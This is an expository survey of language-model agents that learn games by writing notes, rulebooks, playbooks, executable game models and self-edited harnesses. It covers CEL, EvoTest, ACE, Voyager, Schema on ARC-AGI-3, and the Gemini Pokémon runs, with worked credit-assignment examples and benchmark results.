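In one of their AlfWorld examples, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found a mug on desk 1, right beside a lamp, but carried it to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried to switch one on there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, picked up the mug first, then switched on the lamp and succeeded. Its note of the lamp's location had helped, even though it ignored its own advice about the order.

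### Rules first, then strategy

An agent can store what it believes the rules of a game are separately from advice on how to play. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built an agent called CEL that starts a game knowing only which actions are available. It keeps its beliefs about the rules in a rulebook $\mathcal{G}$ and its advice in a playbook $\Pi$, and neither changes during a game. On each turn the model assesses the position in words, predicts what its two most promising actions would do, and takes the better one.

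The learning happens afterwards. Let $\tau_{k-1}$ be the trajectory of the last game and $Z_{k-1}$ its outcome. The model $p$ then writes

$$\mathcal{G}_k \sim p(\cdot \mid \tau_{k-1}, \mathcal{G}_{k-1}), \qquad \Pi_k \sim p(\cdot \mid \tau_{k-1}, Z_{k-1}, \Pi_{k-1}).$$

In the update on the left, which is rule induction, the model reads the trajectory and the old rulebook and writes a better rulebook. In the update on the right, it reads the trajectory, the outcome and the old playbook, and writes a new playbook. Only the playbook update takes the outcome as a separate input. The model needs to know how the game ended to judge whether walking along a wall was wise, but not to learn that the wall is solid.

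In practice, Wang and colleagues merged the two steps into one prompt. Every five games, they showed the model a batch of wins and a batch of losses and asked it to identify what separated them and to write a combined text of rules and strategy.

CEL played three small grid games that give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Each success rate covers 256 games, eight on each of 32 layouts. In Minesweeper, on a 5×5 board with three mines, CEL won 54% of games, while a baseline that knew the true rules but did not learn won 26%. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a 6×6 grid with six holes, CEL won 97% and the baseline won 79%. CEL also won 84% of games in a one-box version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

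These numbers overstate what the written text can do, because reinforcement learning was changing the model's weights at the same time. In a cleaner experiment, a model trained on one game played another with its weights frozen, so only the rulebook and playbook could change. Its success rate rose during play, whether it moved from Minesweeper to Frozen Lake or the reverse. The model trained on Frozen Lake reached 46.9% at Minesweeper, not far below the 53.5% of a model trained on Minesweeper. The rise during play is evidence that the text helped, but the final level also reflects any general skill the model gained in training.

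People can read written rules and find the mistakes in them. CEL's published rulebook for Frozen Lake describes a hole, marked H, as a wall that leaves the player where they were. A few lines later, it describes H as a hazard that ends the game. The playbook for the game advises, "Never move into or adjacent to 'H' cells". It is right to rule out moving into holes, but ruling out every cell next to one is much too broad.

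### One loss, several explanations

It is easy to see how an agent could arrive at that advice. Take a 3×3 version of the game, in which the player starts at P, has to reach G, and can move up, down, left or right:

```
P . .
. H .
. . G
```

The agent knows nothing about H. It moves right, then down, and the game ends with a reward of zero. It writes in its playbook: "Never move next to an H."

This fits the record, because the agent moved next to an H and lost on the following move. But both possible first moves lead to a square beside the hole, so if the agent obeys its new lesson, it can't move.

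A single loss can have several explanations. Entering H may end the game, standing beside H may be fatal one move later, moving down may be fatal, or the game may allow only two moves. Working out which action caused an outcome is called credit assignment. It is hard when the only reward comes at the end, because every move in a lost game gets the same score of zero.

More losses like this one would make things worse by reinforcing the broad lesson, because a player can only fall into a hole from a square next to it. To learn that the lesson is too broad, the agent needs a game in which it stands beside a hole and survives.

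Suppose the agent tries right, right, down, down. It passes through two squares beside the hole (H) and reaches the goal. This win rules out the idea that standing beside H is fatal, as well as the ideas about moving down and a two-move limit, leaving only the explanation that entering H ends the game. The agent can replace its lesson with a rule, "entering H loses, but squares beside it are safe", and a recommendation, "take the shortest route that avoids H itself".

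*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) states the general difficulty in logical form. Suppose an agent made two errors, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and the result was a failure $F$. The record is equally consistent with $F = E_1 \vee E_2$, where either error is enough to cause failure, and $F = E_1 \wedge E_2$, where failure requires both. If the agent corrects only $E_1$, it still fails in the first case but succeeds in the second. The agent cannot tell which case it is in by rereading the trajectory, so it has to change one thing and play again.

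Even the winning game settles the matter only because nothing in this version of Frozen Lake is random. In the more common version, the ice is slippery, and the player sometimes slides in a direction they didn't choose. Keeping away from holes is sound advice there, and one safe passage proves little, so the agent would have to count how often it fell from squares beside a hole. Wang and colleagues turned the slipping off, so this reason for the advice didn't apply to CEL.

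CEL can't have followed its published playbook exactly when it won 97% of its games. With six holes on 36 squares, fewer than half the squares on an average map are neither a hole nor next to one, so an agent that used only those squares would have no route on many maps. Either the playbook comes from an earlier stage of learning, or the model didn't follow part of it, in which case the playbook is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

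### The same adventure fifty times

An agent that plays the same game repeatedly has many chances to correct a bad lesson. *EvoTest* measures this with six text adventures, in which the player types commands such as "unlock door with key". The agent plays each adventure 50 times from the same starting position, with at most 110 commands per game.

Between games, a separate and stronger model, OpenAI's o3, reads the whole transcript, rewrites the written advice given to the agent, adjusts how random the agent's choices are, and revises a small program that summarises progress. A table records which actions raised the score in which situations. The written advice contributes most. In a game called Detective, the agent scored 0.94 with every part in place, 0.82 without the table and 0.52 without new advice. These figures are the agent's total points over all 50 games divided by the most it could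 have earned.

These are the averages over the six adventures. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the player in every row except the one for reinforcement learning, which used Qwen3-32B:

| What changes from game to game | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| Full transcripts of earlier games | 0.13 |
| A running summary of those transcripts | 0.25 |
| The weights, by reinforcement learning | 0.30 |
| Reflections, as in Shinn and colleagues | 0.32 |
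| A population of competing prompts | 0.34 |
| The full *EvoTest* method | 0.47 |

Full transcripts hardly helped. Fox and colleagues similarly found that on ARC-AGI-3, a complete record helped little until the agent had tools to search it. Either the agent has to extract the lesson while playing, or another model has to do it between games.

*EvoTest*'s lead over reinforcement learning is less impressive than it looks, because the two methods used different models to play. When Qwen3-32B both played and wrote the advice, *EvoTest* averaged 0.35 on three of the adventures and reinforcement learning averaged 0.31. The averages also cover a wide range of scores, from 0.94 on Detective to 0.14 on Zork1.

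The advice for a game called Library shows credit assignment going wrong and then partly recovering. The advice began as a single sentence about exploring systematically. In the first episode, the agent took a biography from the rare-books room, got stuck at the security alarm, and kept going back to lock the room again, as if the door were the problem. By episode 3 the advice included checking the book out at the desk, and by episode 11 it included asking a technician about the gates, which makes him leave and makes more points available. The plan was worth 19 points at that stage and 24 by episode 49, when it included a warning that the security gates trap the player in an endless loop of clarifying questions.

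That last version still includes closing and locking the rare-books door, although the notes list no points for it. The step may be necessary, or it may be left over from the original misdiagnosis. The agent could find out by leaving the door unlocked in one game, which would risk little in a series of 50.

Most of the final text is a route through one building, and *EvoTest* acknowledges that such advice might fail if the key were in another room. As with the repeated NetHack dungeon, a higher score does not necessarily mean that the agent got better at this kind of game.

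Luck creates a credit assignment problem of its own, since a poor set of instructions can have one good game. *EvoTest* therefore keeps the previous setup as a candidate alongside the new ones, and chooses the candidate with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{1+n}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the candidate's average score so far, $n$ is the number of games the agent has played with it, $N$ is the number of games played in total, and $\beta$ sets how much the agent favours experiments. The second term is a bonus for setups the agent has tested little. If a new setup wins once by luck and then does badly, its average falls and the agent can return to the old one. When the agent instead always chose the setup that looked best, the score on Detective fell from 0.94 to 0.68.

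### Editing instead of rewriting

A model can lose information each time it rewrites all its notes. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded an extreme case, which they call context collapse. They were running Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites all its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

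ACE keeps its lessons in a playbook, a list of items that each have an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counters for how often the advice helped or did harm. After an attempt, one model call extracts the lessons and another turns them into a few new items or changes to old ones. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then updates the playbook, so an item that no edit mentions stays exactly as it was. A clean-up step removes near-duplicates.

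The counters are a simple form of credit assignment for individual pieces of advice. They are only as good as the model's judgement, because the model marks which items were useful or misleading during the attempt, and nobody reruns the task without an item to see whether it mattered.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE mainly on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email rather than a game. In the cleanest test of item-by-item editing, the agent built its playbook on training tasks and then took the normal-difficulty test. It averaged 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% with one it rewrote each time, and 70.3% with one it edited item by item, so most of the gain depended on the editing method.

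ACE can also learn during the test by attempting each task once and updating the playbook before the next. Across normal and hard tasks, this raised the average score from 42.4% to 56.1%. The paper's headline figure of 59.5% comes from an agent that began the test with a playbook from the training tasks, so it isn't purely the result of learning during the test.

As with the programming problems, lessons need reliable feedback. When the agent had to label terms in financial documents and never found out whether it was right, learning during the test lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. Occasional bad lessons did little damage. In a separate test on the same task, with correct answers available, Zhang and colleagues had a model insert harmful advice. Accuracy was 78.3% without the harmful advice and 76.1% when it was inserted at every fifth step. It fell below the accuracy without a playbook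 only when harmful advice was inserted at every step.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's editing procedure as one of many possible and has an agent search for better ones. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

### Longer playbooks, same mistakes

Games in which no fixed route can work are a harder test. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, ran CEL, the *EvoTest* agent and two others on Four in a Row, 6×6 Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge. They also recorded 32 people learning the same games, and measured the quality of individual moves as well as wins. In Othello, for example, beginners tend to flip as many discs as they can, which often leaves them short of moves later.

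The people's moves improved within about ten matches. By the end of their sessions, 10 of the 11 Othello players were choosing better moves in critical positions. The agents played far more matches, but they improved for short stretches and then slipped back. In all three games, three of the four agents won none of their first ten matches and none of matches 66 to 75. Move quality is better evidence against the agents than win counts, since the median person also won no Othello matches, early or late. The agents' weights were not trained on these games, so CEL had to rely on its text, which may partly explain why it did so much worse than in its original tests.

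One Othello agent lost 12–24 after running out of legal moves near the end. In its reflection, the agent described the shortage of moves but did not identify the much earlier choices that led to it. In the next game it again wrote that the key was to keep moves available, again had to pass twice, and lost 11–25.

In other cases the lesson was correct, but the agent still didn't use it. CEL's strategy for CircleCat already included sealing the exits that several escape routes share, but the agent waited until the cat was one step from the edge before blocking that side, and the cat escaped. The agent then made its strategy about a tenth longer, and in the next game the cat escaped in nearly the same way. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agent needed a short rule that applied at a specific moment, such as closing the top exits before the cat can reach the second row.

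Written advice also can't make up for errors in predicting the next position. In game 50 of Four in a Row, CEL had a very long strategy text and was looking for winning moves. It played a move it had described as winning, but the move didn't win because CEL had predicted the resulting position incorrectly. A few lines of code would have computed that position correctly.

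## Programs written during play

The code an agent writes during a game can be a skill or a game model. A skill is a saved routine that presses the buttons when the agent calls it, such as one that walks the player to the nearest shop. A game model takes a position and an action and predicts the next position without making the move in the game. Part of a game model might be a function that returns the same position when the player walks into a wall. The Four in a Row agent that wrongly thought it had a winning move lacked a game model, because it worked out the next position in words rather than in code.

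A game model is easy to test, because the log pairs every past action with its result. Ordinary code can run the game model on each recorded position and action and compare its prediction with the recorded result. The test uses no moves in the game and doesn't rely on the language model to evaluate its own work.

Advice such as "Never move next to a hole" recommends an action rather than predicting what will happen. If the agent did something else when the advice applied, the log doesn't contain the result of following it. Skills have the same problem, since a new routine would usually have pressed different buttons from the ones in the log. The agent has to run the skill to find out whether it works.

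A rule in plain English can be tested, but less consistently than a program. "Squares remove walls of their own colour" makes a prediction that a language model can compare with the log. But the model has to decide what counts as a square and whether the wall should vanish at once or a move later, and it may decide differently each time it reads the rule. A program fixes those decisions until someone edits the code.

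### Voyager's library of skills

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early agent that learned by saving programs. It used GPT-4, with fixed weights, to play Minecraft, an open-ended game in which players gather materials and make things from them.

To set the agent's curriculum, GPT-4 received a description of what the player was carrying, what was nearby and which tasks had succeeded so far, and proposed an achievable next task, such as making a stone pickaxe once the player had a wooden one. The agent then wrote a program for the task, ran it in the game and revised it in response to error messages and the game's feedback.

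Before the agent saved a program, a separate GPT-4 call judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the agent stored the program in the skill library with a description, so that it could find the program later and call it from new ones. A program for making an iron tool could then reuse an older one for mining ore.

A skill has to be tested in the game, and this check does that, but it covers only one success in one place. A hunting routine that works in an open field might fail in a forest. The check also relies on a language model to judge success, which is fairly safe for many Minecraft tasks because the inventory shows whether the agent has the required item, such as a pickaxe.

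Voyager's programs could also call ready-made commands that the harness supplied for things like moving to a location. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that a planner with such commands gets different support than an agent that plays with a keyboard and mouse does. Later agents have also used skill libraries. In Karten and colleagues' Continual Harness, for example, the model writes reusable skills. A skill library holds only what the agent already knows how to do, so the agent needs a game model to predict what an untried action would do.

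### A wrong prediction and its repair

Take a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. The player P starts in cell 0, cells 3 and 4 are pale blue, and there is a star in cell 6:

```
P . . ~ ~ . *
```

The agent presses right, sees the player move one cell, and writes a first game model:

```
def predict(cell, action):
    step = 1 if action == "right" else -1
    return cell + step
```

It presses right twice more. The player moves to cell 2, as predicted, and then to cell 5, where the program predicted cell 3.

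An obvious repair is that "right" moves the player three cells. That explains the surprise, but replaying the whole log shows that it gets the two earlier moves wrong. Another repair is that the player keeps sliding while on pale blue, which might be ice:

```
def predict(cell, action):
    step = 1 if action == "right" else -1
    cell = cell + step
    while cell in PALE_BLUE:
        cell = cell + step
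    return cell
```

| Start | Action | Observed | First program | "Right moves three" | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | right | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Only the sliding program reproduces all three moves, but it could still be wrong. A program in which cell 3 teleports the player to cell 5 would match the log just as well.

Replay cannot choose between them. Let $H$ be the log and $M$ a candidate program. In a game without randomness, $M$ either reproduces the log or doesn't, so Bayes' rule gives

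$$P(M \mid H) \propto P(M)\cdot \mathbf{1}[M \text{ reproduces } H],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For two programs that both match,

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid H)}{P(M_2 \mid H)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}.$$

The log rules out the programs it contradicts and does not change the relative odds of the others. *Memento 3* (2026) uses this result to describe an agent that revises a written rulebook and an executable program together.

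When several programs reproduce the recorded results equally well, the agent needs another way to choose between them. One option is to prefer simple, general rules. The agent needs some preference of this kind anyway, because a program that merely lists every recorded move with its result would pass every replay but could not predict the result of a new move.

The other option is to run an experiment for which the two programs predict different results. If the agent presses left from cell 5, the sliding rule predicts cell 2 and the teleporter rule predicts cell 4. This test uses at least one action and moves the player away from the star, which pressing right would reach immediately. An agent trying only to finish the current level should press right, but it may then enter the next level with the wrong rule. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), whose subtitle describes a language model that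 "States the Rules but Skips the Test", warns that finishing a level can leave competing explanations unresolved. It studies the same open model that Frieder's competition entry used.

### How Schema works

Schema, which Zeng and colleagues launched in July 2026, gives an agent tools to carry out this cycle on a real game. The language model decides when to use each tool.

The agent begins by identifying the objects. An ARC-AGI-3 screen is only a grid of numbers that stand for colours, so the agent has to decide which groups of cells belong together and which of their properties matter. In the game LS20, for instance, the player carries a symbol that has to match the goal in both shape and colour.

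It then writes the rules as a program $P$:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, x_{t+1}) = P(x_t, o_t, a_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next observation. The program also keeps an internal state $x_t$ for facts that the current screen may not show, such as which switches the player has already pressed. The prediction includes whether the action will complete or fail the level, so the program must represent the game's goal as well as its physics.

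Next, the harness replays the history through the program and lists every step where

$$\hat{o}_{i+1} \neq o_{i+1}.$$

The agent receives the predicted and actual results for each mismatch, edits the program, and runs the whole replay again. On level 3 of LS20, the program's predictions matched 138 of 139 recorded moves. It had predicted that an orange symbol would stay orange, but the symbol turned blue. After the agent added a rule for the object that changes colours, the predictions matched all 139 moves.

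The full replay matters because a repair can break rules that used to work. *Schema*, the paper that followed in September, gives an example from AR25, a game about moving shapes and mirrors. An agent without the replay tool changed how its program identified the selected piece to fix a problem on level 3. The old version had got all 16 recorded moves from level 1 right, but the new version got only one right.

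With a program that fits the history, the agent can plan without taking actions in the game. The agent specifies a target and a search method, and the harness tries sequences of actions inside the program. For the LS20 level, the search examined 795 distinct positions and found a 15-step route. The target can be the end of the level or a situation in which the agent could test a rule it is unsure about.

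Finally, the harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. As long as they match, it doesn't call the language model. At the first mismatch, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns the result to the agent, which goes back to editing.

### What Schema achieved

On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Zeng and colleagues reported 98.98% in July with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases they reran the weak games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The September paper tests each model by itself and compares Schema with the model's ordinary coding harness, which can also run code and keep notes:

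| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

Fable 5 completed all 183 levels with 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The paper lists training data cutoffs in January or February 2026 for all three models, before the games came out in March, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions.

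To find out which parts of the method matter, the Schema team removed them one at a time. These tests used Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No planning tool | 59.2% |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking while a plan runs | 52.4% |

Surprisingly, the agent in the bottom row, which had a program but no checks during a plan, did worse than an agent that described the game in prose. With only ten games, the six-point difference could be chance. A plausible explanation is that a program makes it easy to produce long plans, and a long plan built on a false rule wastes many actions.

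On level 2 of LS20, the unchecked agent predicted that it could refuel at the same station repeatedly, and committed to 43 actions on that basis. The station disappeared after the first action, but the harness still carried out the other 42, and the player ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of this agent's actions came after a plan had already gone wrong.

A correct program isn't enough for efficient play. The agent without the planning tool reached level 5 of LS20 with a program that matched all 252 recorded moves. It then worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the full agent took 65.

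#### Rules in other games

DiG-bench is a set of text games with hidden rules, and in one of them an agent chose informative experiments. The agent can ask whether particular strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a secret rule, and then has to classify new strings in a quiz. GPT-6 Astra, playing through Schema, first guessed that valid strings end in "a". When the game rejected "ba", the agent added the condition that valid strings also start with "a". The game then accepted "ac", which ruled out the revised rule too.

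The agent's next program required more a's than b's. The agent tested this rule by rearranging letters to make "baa", adding another b to make "abba", and putting the a between other letters to make "cad". All three answers matched the program's predictions, and the agent got all eight quiz questions right. However, practice questions in this game don't affect the score, whereas every experiment in ARC-AGI-3 does.

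Over three runs at medium effort, Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public DiG-bench games with Schema and 8.7 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, the averages were 20.3 and 18.0. Schema's advantage therefore shrinks from 10.6 games to 2.3 when the model reasons for longer.

MazeBench tests whether rules still work over a much longer run. Its three-dimensional world has 256 rooms and 100 gems. Some gems lie beyond patches of ice, where the player slides until something stops it. Astra reached the ice after about 2,600 actions, added a sliding rule to its program, and correctly predicted the results of nine further test moves. Almost 25,000 actions later, after the harness had compacted the context at least 35 times, Astra entered a different ice maze. It added the new room's layout, left the movement code unchanged, and found a 38-action route to the gem. Every observation along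 the route matched the prediction.

The agent applied a general rule to a room it had never seen, which is better evidence of learning than a higher score in a repeated dungeon. By action 20,000, the agent's program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the agent that described the world in prose had 6,133 lines of notes. Astra collected 33 gems in all, slightly more than the median of 29 among the top 50 human players. After the same number of actions, it had 30 gems with Schema and 23 with its ordinary coding harness.

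### Does the agent have to keep a game model?

Sergey Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tests whether every agent should write a simulator more directly than Schema's results do, and its findings are mixed. It compares four versions of one coding agent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The first had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain an executable model of the game, and the third received regular prompts to simplify that model by replacing special cases with shared rules. The fourth had to simplify its model and also make it reproduce past observations exactly, and it received programs to check the match.

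With GPT-5.5, the agent that kept only a written description scored higher than the agent with an executable model at both effort levels tested. The simplification prompts helped in three of the four combinations of model and effort. The version with replay checks scored highest in all four, sometimes by a small margin, but used substantially more resources. That version also received templates and checking programs along with its new instructions, so its higher scores can't be attributed to the checks alone.

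Together with Schema's tests, this suggests that much of a program's benefit comes from checking it. An unchecked game model can contain the same mistakes as a page of notes, and maintaining it takes extra work. However, Rodionov points out that exact checking may lead an agent to spend effort reproducing visual details that don't affect play.

Stronger models also have less need to maintain a simulator. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description completed every public level and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It could still run Python at any time, so the result shows that it could succeed without maintaining a simulator, but not that code was useless.

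NVIDIA's agent AVO is another counterexample. Strands Agents reports that AVO scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA had the agent interact with the game more directly instead of centring the system on an explicit program model of the game.

#### What agents write without instructions

Some developers now give the agent a computer and let it decide what to program. According to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, the developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for taking actions and a log of the game. He didn't ask it to write a game model or a search program. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the 25 public games in a single pass and wrote 269 programs, totalling about 12,700 lines.

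The agent wrote code to read the screen in all 25 games and a search function in 23, but a working simulator in only nine. A full game model was apparently worth building in only some games. The agent started afresh in each game, so it could not reuse any of these tools in the next one.

Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts for Strands Agents, or about 29 per game, nearly three times as many as in Berman's run. The number of scripts is a poor measure of how much the agent learned, because a throwaway script that prints one corner of the board counts as much as a complete simulator, and the two developers may have counted differently. Opus 5's training data also runs to May 2026, two months after the public games came out, so the model may have remembered some of what it appears to have discovered in these two runs.

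Letting the model write its own code during play can also work with a much smaller model. The Duck, an agent by Tufa Labs, plays by writing and running Python with an open model of 27 billion parameters. It won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools made the agent worse.

Frieder's competition agent saves the hypotheses it has rejected as well as its scripts. A game model alone has no obvious place for a rejected hypothesis, because the agent deletes the faulty lines when it revises the model. If the agent later proposes the same hypothesis, replaying the log will refute it again without using any actions, as long as the log still contains the move that refuted it the first time. A list of rejected hypotheses is more useful to an agent that can't do such a replay.

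An agent may need several kinds of program for a single game. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It later added one for combat, another for the patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with the screen, which was a small version of Schema's checking step.

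### Astra's shorthand

Astra could not run programs under ARC Prize's Standard harness, but its notes still came to resemble code. ARC Prize describes them as an algebraic shorthand that the model made up as it played. One note on s5i5, the game with the coloured mechanisms, reads "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)". It lists where to click for each operation. Clicking at (39,4) shortens the mechanism of colour 9, and clicking at (59,11) lengthens the one of colour 14.

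Opus 5 did something similar before Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do before.

An equation of this kind is nearly a game model. If a vertical mirror stands at column $m$ and a piece is at column $x$, the reflection appears at

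$$x' = 2m - x,$$

so moving the piece one column to the left moves its reflection one column to the right. The equation makes a definite prediction that anyone can compare with the log. In AR25, the agent without replay checks ended up with a program that moved the reflection two columns instead of one, and a single recorded move was enough to expose the error. But in the Standard harness nothing runs the shorthand. Astra has to do the arithmetic itself on each move, and a wrong coordinate stays in the notes until the model notices that a click didn't do what it expected.

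## Agents that rewrite their own harness

An agent that writes notes or programs still works inside a harness that someone else designed. Its standing instructions stay the same throughout the game, and it can call only the sub-agents it started with. Some problems require a change to the harness itself. For example, an agent instructed to talk to everyone in each town may spend hours rereading the same dialogue. A better instruction will help it more than another note.

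Most of the evidence about agents that make such changes comes from Pokémon, where people first did the work by hand.

### Gemini Plays Pokémon

In 2025, a software engineer with no connection to Google livestreamed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played Pokémon Blue. According to the project's own page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the harness gave the model a screenshot with a grid drawn over it on each turn, along with data from the game's memory, such as the player's position, and a text map that filled in as the player explored. About every 100 actions, the harness replaced the older messages with a summary.

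The model could hand difficult problems to two specialists, each a separate call to Gemini with its own instructions. Pathfinder planned routes through places such as mazes of spinning floor tiles by reasoning alone, without a path-finding program. The Boulder Puzzle Strategist planned the order of pushes in a cave near the end of the game. Gemini chose when to call them, which The Decoder took as a sign that it could tell routine situations from complex ones. Every 25 turns, a third call, Guidance Gemini, reviewed the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next. Its suggestions, based on what the model had learned about the game in training, were often wrong.

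The engineer kept changing the harness during the first run. The engineer said the changes improved the model's general reasoning and gave no hints about particular places, except for telling Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. For the second run, the engineer wiped the agent's memory, fixed the prompts and tools in advance, and promised to start over if the harness needed another change. This made the second run a cleaner test of what Gemini could do with that harness, but the harness still contained what the engineer had learned from watching the first run. For example, it included the boulder specialist because Gemini solved boulder puzzles only occasionally without it.

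Karten and colleagues, who include the project's developer, report that the agent finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, Yellow Legacy (a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow) on hard mode in August, and Crystal in November. They describe it as the first AI system to complete more than one Pokémon role-playing game. In the abstract, they write that it completed Crystal without losing a battle, but in the main text they claim this only for end-game battles, which is the safer reading.

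#### The model builds its own specialists

From Yellow Legacy onward, the developers removed the hand-written specialists and gave the model general tools for defining sub-agents, running code and editing a notepad. The model then wrote its own specialists. For a switch puzzle in Crystal, it drew up a truth table in its notepad. It also planned battles in several stages and named the plans, such as "Operation Zombie Phoenix" for the last fight in Crystal.

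The model was still creating, changing and deleting skills and sub-agents in its harness late in the Yellow Legacy run. Most of the changes were to a few components for navigation and battles.

People still had to repair some faults between runs. The model sometimes left out required parameters when it called a tool, and it often acted on assumptions it hadn't checked. The switch puzzle took days because the agent had skipped a conversation containing the hint it needed.

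How well an agent used these tools depended on the model. In Crystal, with the same harness, Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro and used about 60% fewer tokens. The biggest difference came at a lighthouse with pits in the floor, where both models got stuck. Gemini 3 Pro first treated the pits as dangerous, but after safer options failed, it stepped into one and went on to clear the lighthouse. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept acting on bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get the next badge.

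#### Fourteen versions of a battle adviser

To finish Yellow Legacy, the player has to beat four trainers, called the Elite Four, and then a champion. Karten and colleagues count between 18 and 20 attempts against each of the Elite Four, and the agent beat the champion on its fourth attempt. The counts are probably approximate, because they include more attempts against the second trainer than the first, which shouldn't be possible if the player must fight them in order, as in the original games.

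Between battles, the model kept revising the instructions for its battle adviser, a sub-agent that recommended moves. The developers recovered 14 versions with different structures, from turn 138,119 to turn 160,511. The first was a long chain of vetoes that checked whether a creature would survive. The model revised it four times within twelve turns, then replaced it at turn 139,085 with a much more compact set of rules. Over the next 12,000 turns, the model added checks on the current opponent and its health, and later on the text on screen and what the opponent might do next. At turn 156,631, it reorganised everything under a master agent that passed each decision to one of five named checks.

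Human programmers often work in a similar way, adding special cases until the program becomes unmanageable and then reorganising it. But the flowcharts don't show that the advice improved, because Karten and colleagues measured the size and shape of each version and not how often it won. The agent's eventual victory could be partly due to luck, or to the experience its creatures gained in lost attempts. A direct test would be to save the game just before the first trainer and play the whole series several times with each version.

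The model also revised its battle adviser in Crystal. The developers recovered ten versions from about 6,000 turns around the Battle Tower, a series of fights with special rules. The first version only recommended matchups. Later versions checked which choices the rules allowed and whether a creature had a fatal weakness. The last calculated speeds explicitly.

### How Continual Harness works

Continual Harness, which Karten and colleagues published in May 2026, automates the part that people had played. The agent starts with a minimal harness: a picture of the screen, a text map of the visible area, the eight buttons and a generic system prompt. It has no memories, sub-agents or skills beyond basic ones such as pressing a button. During play it can change all four parts of its harness,

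$$\mathcal{H}_t = (p_t, \mathcal{G}_t, \mathcal{K}_t, \mathcal{M}_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the system prompt, $\mathcal{G}_t$ the set of sub-agents, $\mathcal{K}_t$ the skills and $\mathcal{M}_t$ the memory. At every step, the model uses the current harness to choose an action. After a warm-up of $W$ steps, a refiner reads the most recent part of the trajectory, $\tau_{t-F:t}$, once every $F$ steps and produces a set of edits $\Delta$. The new harness is

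$$\mathcal{H}_{t+1} = \mathcal{H}_t \oplus \Delta,$$

where $\oplus$ means "apply these edits". The code that Karten and colleagues released reads the last 50 steps by default.

The refiner is a separate call to the same model that plays the game. It first looks for signs of failure. The agent may be walking in circles, its tool calls may be failing, it may have stopped making progress on an objective, or it may have passed up chances to explore. The refiner then makes four passes, one for each part of the harness:

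1. It rewrites the system prompt to address the failures it found.
2. It creates sub-agents for jobs of several steps that keep coming up, corrects existing sub-agents that contributed to failures, and deletes those that haven't been useful.
3. It turns successful sequences of actions into skills and repairs any skill whose code crashed.
4. It adds missing facts to memory, updates old ones and lowers the priority of facts about places the agent has left behind.

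Suppose that in 50 steps an agent walks into the same dead end in a cave three times, and its route-finding skill crashes twice because the map contains a symbol the code doesn't recognise. The refiner might add "check the map for unexplored exits before turning back" to the prompt, fix the code to handle the symbol, record the dead end in memory, and leave the sub-agents unchanged. At step 51 the agent continues from the same place in the cave, with the new instructions and a working skill.

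The agent can also make any of these edits itself, using the same tools. The refiner has the advantage of reviewing a whole stretch of play, while the agent is busy choosing its next move and may not notice, for example, that it has come to the same wall three times.

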